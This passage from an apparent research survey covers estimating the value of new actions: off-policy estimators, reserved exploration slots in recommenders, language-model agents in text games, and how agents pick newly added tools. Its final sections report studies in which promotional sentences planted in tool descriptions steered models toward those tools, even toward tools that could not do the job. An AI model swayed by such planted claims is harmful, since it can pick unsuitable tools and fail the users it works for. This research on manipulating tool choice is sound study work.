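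Here $x_i$ describes the $i$-th visitor, $a_i$ is the item shown, $r_i$ is the reward, $\pi_0$ is the logging policy and $\pi$ is the proposed one.

Suppose the old system showed kettle A to a random 80% of visitors and kettle B to the rest. Of 1,000 visitors, 800 saw A and 80 of them bought it, while 200 saw B and 40 bought it. The shop is considering showing A to 20% and B to 80%. Each sale of A counts 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 times, and each sale of B counts 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times. The estimate for the new split is (80 × 0.25 + 40 × 4) / 1,000 = 0.18 sales per visitor, up from 0.12 under the old system.

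Now suppose the shop adds kettle C and considers showing A to 20%, B to 40% and C to 40%. The estimate is (80 × 0.25 + 40 × 2) / 1,000 = 0.10. It would be 0.10 however many people wanted C, because no logged visit involved C.

An algorithm that trains a policy to maximize this estimate would therefore never show C. But this depends on how the shop counts rewards. If a sale counted as 0 and a missed sale as −1, the policy's goal would be the same, but always showing C would get an estimate of 0, the highest possible. The algorithm would then choose to always show C, even though the log still contains no information about it.

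The *doubly robust* estimator adds a model that predicts each item's reward, and uses the log to correct the model's errors. No logged visit can correct the prediction for C, so C's estimated value is just the model's prediction.

The method is correct on average only if the old system had some chance of making every choice the proposed policy might make. A tiny chance is enough, but it makes the estimate very noisy. If the old system had shown C to one visitor in 10,000, each sale of C would count 0.4 / 0.0001 = 4,000 times, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on whether a few sales happened to occur. When users visit several times, the ratios multiply, which adds more noise. Theocharous and colleagues reduce this noise by weighting each reward only by the ratios up to that visit.

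### Building a new item's value from familiar parts

Kishimoto, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Contextual Bandits in the Presence of New Actions*, estimate the value of new actions from the features those actions share with logged ones. Their example is choosing a thumbnail for a film. Each thumbnail shows two of three characters (a man, a woman and a child), has its title at the top, centre or bottom, and uses large or small lettering. The old system used only some of the 18 possible thumbnails.

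Their starting point is the method that Swaminathan and colleagues used for pages of search results, which assumes that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. For thumbnails it works like this:

1. Write each thumbnail as a vector with one entry for each feature value. There are eight entries, and each thumbnail has a 1 in three of them and a 0 elsewhere.
2. Using the old system's choice probabilities for a given user, compute a matrix $\Gamma$ that records how often each pair of feature values appears together.
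3. For each logged view, multiply the thumbnail's vector by the reward and then by $\Gamma^{\dagger}$, the *pseudoinverse* of the matrix. This separates the contributions of features that the old system tended to show together. On average, it gives a value for each feature.
4. Add up the feature values of any thumbnail, logged or new, to estimate its reward, and adjust the policy to favour thumbnails with high estimates.

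Kishimoto and colleagues extend the method to let the first $s$ features interact. With $s = 2$, for example, a title at the bottom could work well on a thumbnail showing a man and a child but badly on one showing a man and a woman. The extension requires the old system to have had some chance of showing every combination of those $s$ features. If all the features can interact, the old system must have been able to show every thumbnail, so none can be new.

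The paper claims that its estimate is correct on average if these two assumptions hold, but they are not sufficient. Suppose the old system used large titles only with a man and a woman, and small titles only with a man and a child, always in the same position. Viewers watched 30% of the time with the first thumbnail and 20% with the second. A new thumbnail with a man, a woman and a small title uses only feature values that appear in the log, but it is worth 30% if the characters caused the difference and 20% if the title size did. The proof assumes that any change in the effects assigned to the features that leaves the logged thumbnails' rewards unchanged also leaves the new ones' rewards unchanged, which is false here. The estimate also needs the span condition from linear bandits, which a varied log may satisfy.

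Their full method, PONA, updates the policy with a weighted average of two signals:

$$\kappa \cdot \nabla \hat V_{\text{features}} + (1-\kappa)\cdot \nabla \hat V_{\text{doubly robust}}$$

The feature-based signal can favour new actions. The doubly robust signal is better for choosing among old ones because it needs no assumption about how features combine.

In simulations with 243 actions and logs of 500 to 4,000 records, policies trained with the reweighting or doubly robust estimator never chose a new action. The doubly robust formula allows a policy to choose a new action if the reward model predicts a high reward for it, so the model or policy in these simulations probably covered only the old actions. A policy trained on the feature-based signal alone chose good new actions with 2,000 or more records but had a lower overall reward than the doubly robust policy. PONA chose new actions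 and matched the doubly robust policy's overall reward.

The results were similar on KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 users of a video app have watched nearly all of 3,327 videos, so the reward of almost any choice is known. The researchers grouped the videos into 117 actions by tag and category. PONA again matched the doubly robust policy overall, and it chose better new actions than a model that predicted rewards from features, which did no better on new actions than random choice.

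PONA therefore gave new actions some exposure with little or no loss, but it brought little overall gain. Requiring a larger share of new actions lowered the overall reward. Choosing $\kappa$ is also difficult. The paper suggests tuning it on held-out log data with the usual estimators, but the simplest of these assigns every new action a value of zero, which pushes $\kappa$ down. The paper's minimum share for new actions can counter this, but the log provides no basis for choosing that minimum.

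### Choosing new text that the old system could have written

Some actions are new only because there are so many possibilities. If a news site generates headlines with a language model, hardly any headline appears twice in its log. Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data*, handle this case with a method called PolicyLift:

1. A network sorts logged actions into a small number of codes, which should predict the reward and appear with many kinds of context.
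2. A second model estimates the reward of each code in each context and picks the best one, skipping any code that the old system was too unlikely to use there.
3. The old system generates candidate texts until one has the chosen code.

Suppose headlines phrased as questions get clicks from 4% of readers and other headlines from 2%, and the old system writes a question 20% of the time. Its average click rate is then 2.4%. PolicyLift would choose the question code and generate five headlines on average to get one question, which raises the average to 4%. The new headlines follow the same distribution as the old system's questions, so their average reward carries over exactly if the code estimates are right. However, PolicyLift doesn't look for the best question.

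On a benchmark where a language model writes personalized film descriptions, PolicyLift raised the average reward from 0.103 to 0.236. Two methods that also had access to the prompts behind each text scored 0.227 and 0.268, and their error ranges overlapped with PolicyLift's. In a test with headlines for real articles, PolicyLift gained 0.048 over the old system and random codes gained 0.040, a difference within the margin of error. Simulators generated all the rewards in these tests.

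PolicyLift can produce a sentence that nobody has written before, but only if the old system had some chance of producing it. It can't recommend a kettle that wasn't in the shop when the old system was making recommendations, unless engineers first add the kettle to the old system's options. The old system would then determine how often the kettle came up.

### Reserving space for new items

Platforms can also guarantee new items some exposure. Wang and colleagues tested this on a Google platform with billions of users by reserving one slot on the page for recent or little-watched items, while the usual system filled the others. A two-tower model nominated 50 such items for each user, and a filter removed those that had already received enough attention to compete for the other slots. A quick scorer then cut the list to ten, and the main ranking network picked one.

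The quick scorer estimates how often showing an item leads to a good click, meaning that the person clicks and stays for at least ten seconds. It starts each item with a *prior*, an assumed record based on other new items. For example, the prior might be 1 good click in 20 showings, or 5%. If a new item then gets 3 good clicks in 10 showings, its estimate rises to 4/30, or 13%. If it gets none in 100, the estimate falls to 1/120, or 0.8%. The scorer uses Thompson sampling, so it ranks items by random draws from the range of plausible rates instead of by the averages. An item with few showings has a wide range, so its draw is sometimes high enough for it to be shown again.

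Over a month, the reserved slot reduced the total time users spent on the platform by 0.12%. Positive interactions with new items rose by 2.52%, and time spent on small creators' content rose by 5.5%. Creators also uploaded more.

An experiment that divided only the users would have missed some of these effects. If half the users get a reserved slot, a video that becomes popular through it will also appear to the other half. Wang et al. and Su et al. therefore divided the items too, so that, for example, 5% of users saw only their own 5% of the items.

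Su and colleagues used this design to count the videos that became successful after leaving the reserved slots. Within seven days, 119% more videos reached 100 positive interactions than in the group without reserved slots, and 58.5% more reached 1,000. Over three months, about 50% more reached 10,000, and the gain was similar at 1 million and 10 million.

Researchers hid a random share of videos from some users for four weeks to test whether users benefit from a wider choice. The more videos they hid, the more the number of satisfied daily users fell. This is only indirect evidence for exploration, because hiding established videos may not be the exact reverse of discovering new ones.

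Dividing the catalogue may distort an experiment's results. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) compared groups that were treated the same except that they saw posts from different shares of creators. Groups that saw posts from fewer creators engaged less with new posts. The number of brief views hardly changed, but fewer people watched to the end. A smaller catalogue probably contains fewer posts that suit each viewer, so an experiment on 5% of the catalogue may not predict exactly what a reserved slot would do on the whole platform.

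Using more traffic for exploration can also do less harm to recommendation quality. *Online Matching* (2023) reports a test on another Google system that used 6% of user traffic to explore about a tenth of roughly ten million recent videos. Exploration lowered quality much less than in an earlier test with 2% of traffic and a slightly larger set of videos, probably because the system found the good videos sooner.

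### Features, exploration rules and popularity

Features mainly decide which users see a new item. They can't distinguish a good video from a bad one on the same topic by the same creator. In Su and colleagues' experiments, random assignment should have given both groups videos with similar features and quality, so the extra successes in one group came from the exploration rule, which gave good videos a chance to collect the clicks they needed. The successful videos had a similar spread of popularity in both groups, so the reserved slots did not mainly promote weaker videos that stalled after their initial exposure.

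Su and colleagues also tested a method that gave new videos more exposure while still making them compete with established ones. Their ranking network replaced each score with a random draw around it, with more variation where the network was less certain. Its uncertainty was higher for recent and unpopular videos, with correlations of −0.35 with age and −0.26 with popularity. The number of videos reaching 1,000 interactions in a week rose by 5.7%, about a tenth of the gain from reserved slots. This suggests that competition from older videos holds new ones back a good deal, though the two methods may also have differed in how much exposure they gave. The random draws had the advantage of increasing the number of satisfied users during the six-week test without needing a separate slot.

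Who sees a new product can matter more than how often it is shown. *AliBoost* (2025) describes how Alibaba promotes new products with a bidding system that controls how quickly it spends each product's budget and favours valuable, engaged users. When the researchers switched the bidding system off, new products' share of traffic fell by 9%, but their click rate fell by 45% and their sales by 42%. Most of the loss therefore came from showing the products to less suitable users or at less suitable times.

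## How do language models propose and rank actions in text-based games?

Unlike a recommender, which can list its items, a player of a text-based game has to think up each action and type it as a command. The program describes a scene, the player types something like "open case", and the program replies with the result. In one room of the classic game *Zork I*, the description mentions a door nailed shut, a trophy case and a large rug. The useful command is "move rug", which uncovers a trap door.

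Most possible commands in a text-based game have no effect. A vocabulary of 700 words allows 240 billion four-word strings. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu et al., 2019) estimates that a game might understand 100 million of them, and that about a hundred might change anything in a given situation. No agent can find those hundred by trying strings at random. Many useful commands also matter in only one game, so an agent trained on other games may never have tried them and has to guess from their wording whether they will help.

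### Admissible commands

Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Keep CALM and Explore*, call a command *admissible* in a state if the game understands it and it changes the state. An admissible command can still be useless, such as throwing an egg at a sword, or fatal, such as jumping off a cliff. A command that only returns information, such as examining an object, generally isn't admissible, though the player may need the information.

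Hausknecht and colleagues built Jericho, software that lets agents play human-written games with the game's score as the reward. Jericho can also list admissible commands. To do this, it saves the game, fills templates such as "put _ in _" with the objects present, and tries each resulting command, reloading the saved game between attempts. If a command changes the game's internal record of objects and places, Jericho adds it to the list. The method occasionally misses a command whose effect lies outside that record.

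The list of valid commands works like a perfect action mask that the software recomputes every turn. It also reveals information that a human player would have to discover. If "unlock box" is on the list, there must be a locked box. Some commands, such as picking up gold, look good whatever the situation. The list also makes exploration much easier, because an agent can try each of a hundred commands many times.

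Hausknecht and colleagues compared agents on 32 games. An agent that chose from a list of valid commands averaged 10.7% of the maximum score. Another agent built its own commands from templates and averaged 6.1%, although it had used the list as a guide during training. It suffered more from maximization bias because it had far more commands to choose from. An agent that picked at random from 11 basic commands, such as "north" and "take all", averaged 1.8%.

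### Scoring a command from its text

The agent that chose from the list used a network design from He, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*. It takes the action as input, but it has separate networks for the two kinds of text. One turns the description of the state into a vector $h_s$, the other turns a command into a vector $h_a$, and their dot product is the estimated action value:

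$$Q(s,a) = h_s^\top h_a$$

Both vectors start out small, so every command initially scores near 0.

He and colleagues tested the design on two games that offer the player a few written options at each step. *Saving John* offers up to four, and *Machine of Death*, which has random events, offers up to nine. The researchers gave each ending a reward between −20 and 30 and shuffled the options every time, so that an agent couldn't learn to pick by position. After training, they had two people reword nearly all the options in *Machine of Death* and tested the agents on the new wording without retraining. The table shows average rewards for the versions with 100-number layers:

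| Agent | *Saving John* | *Machine of Death* | *Machine of Death*, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 4.4 | 3.3 | not tested |
| One network reading the state and one option | 7.9 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| One network reading the state and all options | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Separate networks for state and option | 18.7 | 11.2 | 10.5 |

Untrained agents scored about −7 and −8 on the two games. On *Machine of Death*, eight people averaged −5.5 on their first attempts and 16.0 with experience.

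The reworded options test how the network handles descriptions it has never seen. In one scene, people on the street look up in terror and flee. The network gave "Look up" a value of 16.6 and the reworded "Turn up and look" 17.5. It gave "Ignore the alarm of others and continue moving forward" −21.5 and the reworded "Disregard the caution of others and keep pushing ahead" −11.9, still far below either version of looking up.

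He and colleagues conclude that the network generalizes to unseen descriptions, but the test was fairly easy. The network's input was only the counts of each word in a text, and the two versions of the bad option share "the", "of", "others" and "and", so common words may explain part of the match. About 19% of the words in the new options were absent from the training vocabulary. More importantly, only the wording was new, and each option still had the same effect in the same scenes as in training.

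### A language model that proposes commands

Without a supplied list of actions, the agent needs another source of candidates. Yao, Rao and colleagues developed CALM, which gets them from a language model trained on what players type. The model is GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, which is small by today's standards. They started from a version already trained on web text and trained it further on transcripts of people playing text games together. The full collection covers 590 games, but for the main tests they removed every transcript of the 28 Jericho games used to test the agent.

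The model reads the game's last two messages and the command between them, then predicts the player's next command one token at a time. The probability of a command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(a \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(a^i \mid a^{1}, \ldots, a^{i-1}, c)$$

Here $c$ is the recent text and $a^i$ is the $i$-th of the command's $m$ tokens. If the model gives "move" a probability of 0.2 and then gives "rug" 0.5, "move rug" has a probability of 0.1. A command that never appears in the transcripts can score well if people used similar words in similar scenes.

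In each state, CALM proposes its 30 most probable commands. A small classifier drops those that seem inadmissible, judging by the game's replies. The network of He and colleagues then estimates an action value for each remaining command, and the agent samples one from a softmax over these values. This network is trained by reinforcement learning during play, while the language model stays fixed so that it doesn't become too specialized in one game.

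As in batch-constrained Q-learning, the agent can never choose an action that the proposing model does not propose. On expert walkthroughs of the 28 games, the first 15 proposals included about 30% of the admissible commands, and all 30 included about 40%.

| Agent | Uses the list of admissible commands | Average share of maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Network of He and colleagues | yes | 13.0% |
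| KG-A2C, which also builds a map of facts about the game | during training | 10.8% |
| CALM | no | 9.4% |
| NAIL, which follows handwritten rules | no | 5.6% |
| CALM with simple word-pair counts instead of GPT-2 | no | 5.5% |

CALM beat both list-using agents on eight games. Yao and colleagues suggest this is because people never type some of the useless commands on the list, so CALM doesn't spend time on them. CALM scored nothing on nine games, and at least one list-using agent scored on five of those. In *Pentari*, for example, KG-A2C averaged 50.7 points out of 70. CALM's 30 proposals may never have included the command needed there.

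"Unseen games" in this test means games the language model had not seen. The ranking network trained on each test game for a million steps, and the score comes from the end of that training. The test therefore shows that knowledge of which commands are worth trying carries over to new games, but it gives little evidence about whether an agent can rank them well on a first attempt. Replacing the ranking network with random choice among the 30 proposals lowered the average score to 1.8%.

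Without training on game transcripts, GPT-2 didn't produce commands that the games could understand. With the transcripts but without the earlier training on web text, CALM scored 6.8%. The standard version's score fell to 5.6% when it proposed only ten commands, because the first ten were mostly simple ones such as "east". Its score rose to 10.9% when transcripts of some of the test games were added to its training data, though the largest gains were on games whose transcripts weren't added.

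Ranking also limited the agents' scores. If they had reliably repeated the best scores they reached while exploring with CALM's proposals, they would have averaged 14.7%, more than any agent in the table.

### Replacing the text with meaningless codes

An agent that reads text may learn nothing about what the words mean. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) tested this in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded* on He and colleagues' network, which was given the list of admissible commands. They used a hash function to turn each text into a number, then generated a random vector from that number. The same text always got the same vector, but two texts that differed by one word got unrelated vectors, so a person who saw only the vectors could hardly play.

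Over 12 games, the agent averaged 25% of the maximum score with the codes and 21% with the text. It did worse with the codes on only one game, *Zork I*, where it averaged 35.5 points instead of 39.4. A third version of the agent, which could read the commands but saw only the name of its location instead of the full description, averaged 12%. The agent's scores evidently depended more on telling situations apart than on understanding them.

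These agents play one game repeatedly, for 100,000 steps in this experiment, and most games respond the same way each time. The same scenes and commands therefore recur, and the network can learn a value for each combination, as if filling in a table. Codes may even help, because a network that reads text may treat similar descriptions as nearly the same. In *Zork I*, for example, going through the trap door is deadly without the lantern and leads to new rooms with it, but the two descriptions differ by only a word or so.

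With these codes, as with Sinii and colleagues' random vectors, the agent must try a command to learn about it, which is practical only because the supplied list is short. The result therefore shows that an agent can do well on this benchmark without using meaning, but not that a text-reading network never uses meaning. A code-based agent would have had to guess in He and colleagues' rewording test, because every reworded option would have had a new random vector.

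Yao and colleagues blame the set-up, since training and testing on the same game rewards memorizing. They recommend removing the list and testing agents on games they have not played. In a small transfer test, they took networks trained on *Zork I*, kept the parts that read text, and retrained the rest on *Zork III* for 10,000 steps.

The ordinary text-reading network did worse on *Zork III* than the code-based one, which scored about 0.3 out of 7. But a network also trained to identify which command led from one message to the next scored about 1. Agents trained only on *Zork III* for ten times as long reached only about 0.4. So what a network learns about language in one game can help in another if its training encourages it to represent the effects of commands. This evidence comes from two very similar games, and the scores were low.

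Gu, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games*, argue that codes and text serve different purposes, and that a code can help with memory. When they gave a text-reading network an additional code for the exact state of the game, its average score over six games rose from 28% to 37% of the maximum. When they kept that code but removed the parts of the network that read text, the average fell to 22%, and the score on *Zork I* fell from 53.6 points to 6.25.

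They take the drop as confirmation that language matters for generalizing between similar situations. But the code-based agent from 2021, which had no access to meaning, averaged 34% on the same six games. It had separate codes for the game's message, the player's possessions and the location, so two situations with the same possessions still shared a code. With a single code for the whole state, opening a window makes the entire state look new. Most of the drop probably comes from losing this overlap, which doesn't depend on understanding words.

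### Language models that play without training on the game

Large language models now play these games directly. The model reads the history and writes the next command, so it proposes and ranks actions in one step. Its weights don't change during play, so whether it chooses a command it has never used in the game depends on its earlier training and the text it is given.

Three recent evaluations let models type commands freely. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 122 games with a prompt of a few lines. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) used 25 commercial Infocom games and let models return to any earlier point in a game. *Playing With AI* (Gerrits, 2026) ran models only on *Zork I*, five times for each combination of model and prompt.

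| Evaluation | Games | Most turns allowed | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | 54 human-written games from Jericho | 100 | 13.4% of the maximum score |
| Phan and colleagues, without hints | 25 Infocom games | 500 | GPT-5: 37.8% of progress checkpoints, no game finished |
| Phan and colleagues, with the official hint booklets | the same | 500 | GPT-5: 70.0%, five games finished |
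| Gerrits | *Zork I* | 500 | Claude Opus 4.5: about 75 of 350 points |

The rows use different measures and limits, so they do not show a trend. In Cui and colleagues' test, for example, even a perfect player could earn only 57% of the total score within 100 turns. The same models scored far higher on artificial games with clear tasks, such as following a recipe, where the best averages ranged from 82% to 100%.

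Claude Opus 4.5 scored 75 points on *Zork I*. The best agent that Gu and colleagues designed averaged 51 after 100,000 steps of practice with a supplied list, though it had only 100 turns per game. Claude may have learned about the game from its training text, since walkthroughs of famous games are easy to find online and Cui and colleagues consider it likely that many models trained on them. While playing *Zork I*, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the maze "has a specific solution". A command can therefore be familiar to an agent from its training text even if the agent has never played the game.

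A detailed prompt based on the game's manual, which explained commands and strategy, did not raise scores in Gerrits's test. The hint booklets in *TextQuests* helped much more, but they guide the player through individual puzzles.

More often, models repeated old commands. ChatGPT 5.2 repeatedly went back to open a mailbox it had already emptied. Phan and colleagues found that as the record of a game grew longer, models became more likely to repeat actions from it than to make new plans. Models also falsely recalled picking up objects. In one game, most of them failed to climb back down a cliff, though they only had to reverse the directions they had used on the way up. Neither study measured the probabilities of individual commands, so it is unclear whether the models rated the untried commands poorly or never considered them.

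Some agents still choose from the supplied list of commands. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a prompt that asks a language model to suggest several commands from the list and rate its confidence in each from 0 to 100. The prompt states that any other command will fail, which isn't quite true, since the list can miss admissible commands and generally leaves out those that only return information. An agent that uses the list needs to rank commands but not invent them, so its game scores are not comparable with those of agents that write their own.

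Newer models have made some progress on a game written as a test. In *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited*, James describes software that makes a model state hypotheses, predict the results of its actions and update a map, and reports that recent models all failed anyway. A later post, *claude opus 5 just beat my text based adventure game*, reports the first solution of a custom ten-room game, by Claude Opus 5 running in similar software. The player has to find three keys and operate a crank that rotates a room. The author wrote the game from scratch, so the model is less likely to have read a solution. But this is a single success on a game far smaller than the Infocom ones, which can take hundreds of precise commands to finish.

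## How do language-model agents treat newly added tools?

Language models call tools by writing text, much as they type commands in a text game. To connect a tool, a developer adds its name, a description and a list of the fields it accepts to the model's input. An email tool might be named "send_email", with the description "Sends an email to one person" and the fields "to", "subject" and "body". To use it, the model writes the name and fills in the fields. Software outside the model then sends the email and adds the result to the model's input.

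The email tool needs no new output, and its text serves as its action embedding, as with any described action. Jain and colleagues computed their embeddings from recordings of what each tool did, but here the tool's provider writes the description, and the model never sees the program behind it. The model's input also includes all the available tools together, so a new tool can change the model's preferences among the old ones.

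Developers now train models on a wide range of tools. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tasks that use 1,107 tools in total, with about 62 available in each task on average. If the tools were spread evenly, each would appear in one task in 18, about as often as each tool appears in Jain and colleagues' ball puzzles.

### Adding outputs for new actions

*Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* gives the model a separate output for each new action. The model normally writes text, but it can choose a special action that switches it to an outside environment such as a calculator. There it can choose only that environment's actions, such as pressing a digit or a plus sign. Pressing the equals sign adds the result to the text and returns the model to writing.

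If an action's description is a single token, such as "calculate", the researchers copy that token's output weights to the new action, so the two always have the same score. If the model would have written "calculate" with a probability of 0.05 at some point in the text, the word and the action each get a probability of 0.05 / 1.05, or about 0.048. The model therefore starts out more likely to use the calculator where the word would fit.

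This starting probability may still be too low where a calculation is needed, so the researchers add forced trials during reinforcement learning. The method copies each attempt at a problem up to a point where the model was fairly likely to write "calculate", then switches to the calculator and lets the model continue. If all the ordinary attempts at a problem fail, the model learns from the forced ones according to how much better they did. Otherwise it learns from the ordinary attempts.

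The main tests were four kinds of number problem. In Countdown, for example, the model has to combine four given numbers to reach a target. The table shows the percentage of exact answers from a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Method | Arithmetic | Countdown | Word problems | Counting digits | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23 | 12 | 24 | 74 | 33 |
| Calls written as text, learned from examples and then by reinforcement | 56 | 67 | 34 | 93 | 62 |
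| Calls written as text, explained in the prompt, then reinforcement | 80 | 61 | 33 | 99 | 68 |
| The same with forced trials | 65 | 55 | 52 | 95 | 67 |
| Extra outputs with forced trials | 78 | 84 | 54 | 99 | 79 |

Extra outputs helped most on Countdown, where the model has to change its plan after seeing each result. In a separate Countdown test, a 3-billion-parameter model with extra outputs scored 80% with forced trials and 75% without them. Without the prompt's explanation of the calculator, the scores were 77% and 74%, so the models learned to use actions that their input didn't describe. The comparison did not include random starting weights, so it doesn't show how much the copied weights contributed.

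In another task, the model sorted hidden numbers by choosing pairs to compare or swap. It solved every problem with four numbers but not every problem with five. All these results come after reinforcement learning with the new actions, so they measure adaptation to them.

### Tools held out of training

A model may fail to pick a new tool that would help, pick it but fill in its fields wrongly, or call it correctly and still fail the task. *GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) scored tool choice and field filling separately. The study started with 800 questions that each had a suitable tool, then used GPT-4o to generate weaker tools and more questions. For a question about New York restaurants and their cuisines, a weaker tool might list the restaurants but not the cuisines.

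Their training examples came in pairs. In one example, the best tool was missing, so the model had to answer directly or use a weaker tool. In the other, the best tool was available and the model had to choose it. The table shows the percentage of correct results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o, which received no extra training:

| Training | Right tool | Right field names | Right values |
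|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 61 | 50 |
| Original questions only | 48 | 43 | 38 |
| One example from each pair | 60 | 73 | 67 |
| Both examples from each pair | 90 | 86 | 78 |
| None (GPT-4o) | 76 | 72 | 64 |

Training on the original questions made the model better at picking tools but worse at filling in their fields, so a single success rate would not have shown both changes.

On test questions that had appeared in training without the new tool, paired training improved tool choice by 18.4% on average over the best alternative. The improvement was only 2.8% when both the question and the tool were new. The main difficulty in this test may therefore have been giving up an old response once a better tool became available.

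A result from He and colleagues also fits this explanation. When they trained models only on examples related to the test, accuracy in picking tools fell from 45% without training to 12% for one model, and from 41% to 17% for another. It fell for a third model and rose slightly for a fourth. Those examples presumably included the test questions with the best tool missing, so the models may have learned to do without it. He and colleagues conclude that models memorize tools more than they understand them. The new tools in these tests came from the same process as the training tools, so less familiar ones might be harder still.

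*Chain-of-Tools* (2025) measured a related mistake. It trained on 999 tools, held out 837 others, and counted how often a model called a trained tool when the question required a held-out one.

The scores from He and colleagues don't show whether the tool calls were useful, because the team did not run the tools. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, measured the final answers. They trained models to make a few trial calls before solving a task, first by copying examples from a stronger model and then by reinforcement learning based on whether the final answers were correct. Their comparisons included the method from *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025), which had reported that reinforcement learning with a carefully designed reward beat imitation of example calls by 15%.

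The table shows the percentage of tasks a 7-billion-parameter model solved on two benchmarks outside its training data:

| Training | Film database | Questions needing several tools |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 17 |
| Imitating example calls | 65 | 27 |
| Method of Qian and colleagues | 67 | 32 |
| Trial calls first | 86 | 37 |

All the training methods helped with questions that needed several tools. On the film database, imitation and the method of Qian and colleagues did slightly worse than no training, and another reinforcement-learning method scored only 56%. The benchmarks differ from the training data in their questions as well as their tools, so unfamiliar tools may not explain all of these results.

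Gao and colleagues also sorted the tools into low, medium and high similarity groups by how closely their documentation resembled that of the training tools. On 330 questions that each needed tools from all three groups, a model trained on fixed sequences of correct calls used the high-similarity tools most, while the model trained to make trial calls used all three groups almost equally. The second model also succeeded more often when it called low-similarity tools, and its advantage in correct answers was larger on questions that needed them.

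A trial call can do harm, such as changing a customer's records, just as the trials of Sinii and colleagues' agent can. Gao and colleagues recommend safeguards or an isolated test environment.

### Changing only the wording or the order

Researchers can study a model's preferences separately from differences in usefulness by giving it tools that do the same job. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models two identical tools in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*. GPT-4.1 used the first one correctly in 80% of tests and the second in 14%. A smaller model never used the second one correctly.

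They then added a sentence to one tool's description, claiming that it was the most effective function for its purpose and that models should call it whenever possible. Averaged over both orders, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78% of tests and the original in 11%. The edit had almost no effect on overall performance. The model used at least one tool correctly in 79% of tests, compared with 81% when the tools were identical.

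Wording can also lead a model to choose a tool that cannot do the job. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) added praise with no checkable claims to one of two tools. The praise raised that tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points in two small OpenAI models. For the smaller model, a checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, worked about as well as a single superlative.

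Wang also added praise to tools with a numerical limit too low for the request. The smaller model picked these tools in 16% of trials without praise and 51% with it. For a 300 MB file, it picked a tool limited to 5 MB in half of the trials without praise and 80% with it. Neither model ever picked a tool that didn't cover the required region or language. Wang separated numerical limits from region and language limits after seeing the data, and describes the main results as provisional until raters have checked the phrases. The smaller model chose correctly in 49% of trials when the tools were praised and their limits were in ordinary sentences, 84% when the praise was removed, and 88% when the limits were also listed in separate fields.

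Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, changed one part of a tool's text at a time and tested five models from 2026. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools. Li and colleagues estimated the effects of wording and position with a softmax:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta x_i+\gamma_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_j+\gamma_j}}$$

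Here $x_i$ is 1 if tool $i$ has one of two wordings and 0 if it has the other, $\beta$ is the effect of that wording, and $\gamma_i$ is the effect of the tool's position in the list. When GPT-5.4 mini chose between email tools whose first field was called either "to" or "recipient_id", $\beta$ was 4.13. A tool with "to" was therefore about 62 times ($e^{4.13}$) as likely to be chosen as one with "recipient_id" in the same position.

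Field names and their arrangement usually had a larger effect than descriptions or tool names. The table shows how often the models chose the edited tool over an otherwise identical one. Each range covers all five models:

| Edit to one of two email tools | Chosen |
|---|---|
| "to" renamed "recipient_id" | 1–10% |
| "to" renamed "receiver" | 35–51% |
| "body" renamed "text" | 46–55% |
| Optional "cc" field added | 45–63% |
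| Optional "cc" field added, and the request asks for a copy to someone | 100% |

When the request asked for a copy, the models chose the tool with the "cc" field even if it came second. But if that tool also used "recipient_id" instead of "to", three of the models chose it in only 53–67% of these trials. A misleading field name can therefore keep a model from using a tool it needs.

Position mattered most when the text gave the models little basis for a choice. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, where two tools differed only in a server or tool name, each of the five models chose the first-listed tool in at least 92% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first tool every time in that task, but in an exploratory test by Wang it chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. A model's position preference evidently depends on the test set-up. Li and colleagues also switched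 off the models' reasoning or set it to a minimum, so models that reason longer might choose differently.

### Wording, familiarity and earlier training

These experiments show that wording affects which tool a model chooses, but the reason could be what the words mean or how familiar they are. "To" is more common in email tools than "recipient_id", so it may have appeared more often in the models' training data. Two of Li and colleagues' results suggest that meaning matters too. The preference against "recipient_id" disappeared when both tools had the same explanation of the field, and "receiver" did far better than "recipient_id" even though the requests never used the word "receiver". A field for an ID is probably a poor match for a request that contains an email address.

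Similarly, in another test, the models preferred a code-sharing tool with separate "owner" and "repo" fields to one with a single "repository" field. When the request gave the owner and repository as one path, the preference weakened in all five models and reversed in one.

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested familiarity more directly. They offered models five interchangeable tools at a time and found that the best predictor of choice was how closely a tool's description matched the request, though the features they measured explained less than 40% of the variation. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3.5 million tokens of text filled with the details of one language-identification tool, without rewarding the model for using it. The model chose that tool 0.6% of the time before this training, 12.2% after a third of it and 12.8% by the end,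 still below the 20% expected if it chose evenly among the five.

Blankenstein and colleagues also replaced the names and descriptions of all the tools with random text, and some preferences remained. These may have come from the field names, which they left partly intact. They found that scrambling only the field descriptions had little effect, whereas Li and colleagues found that changes to fields mattered most. The two results may be compatible, because Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the field descriptions of every tool at once, while Li and colleagues gave one tool better or worse field names than its rivals.

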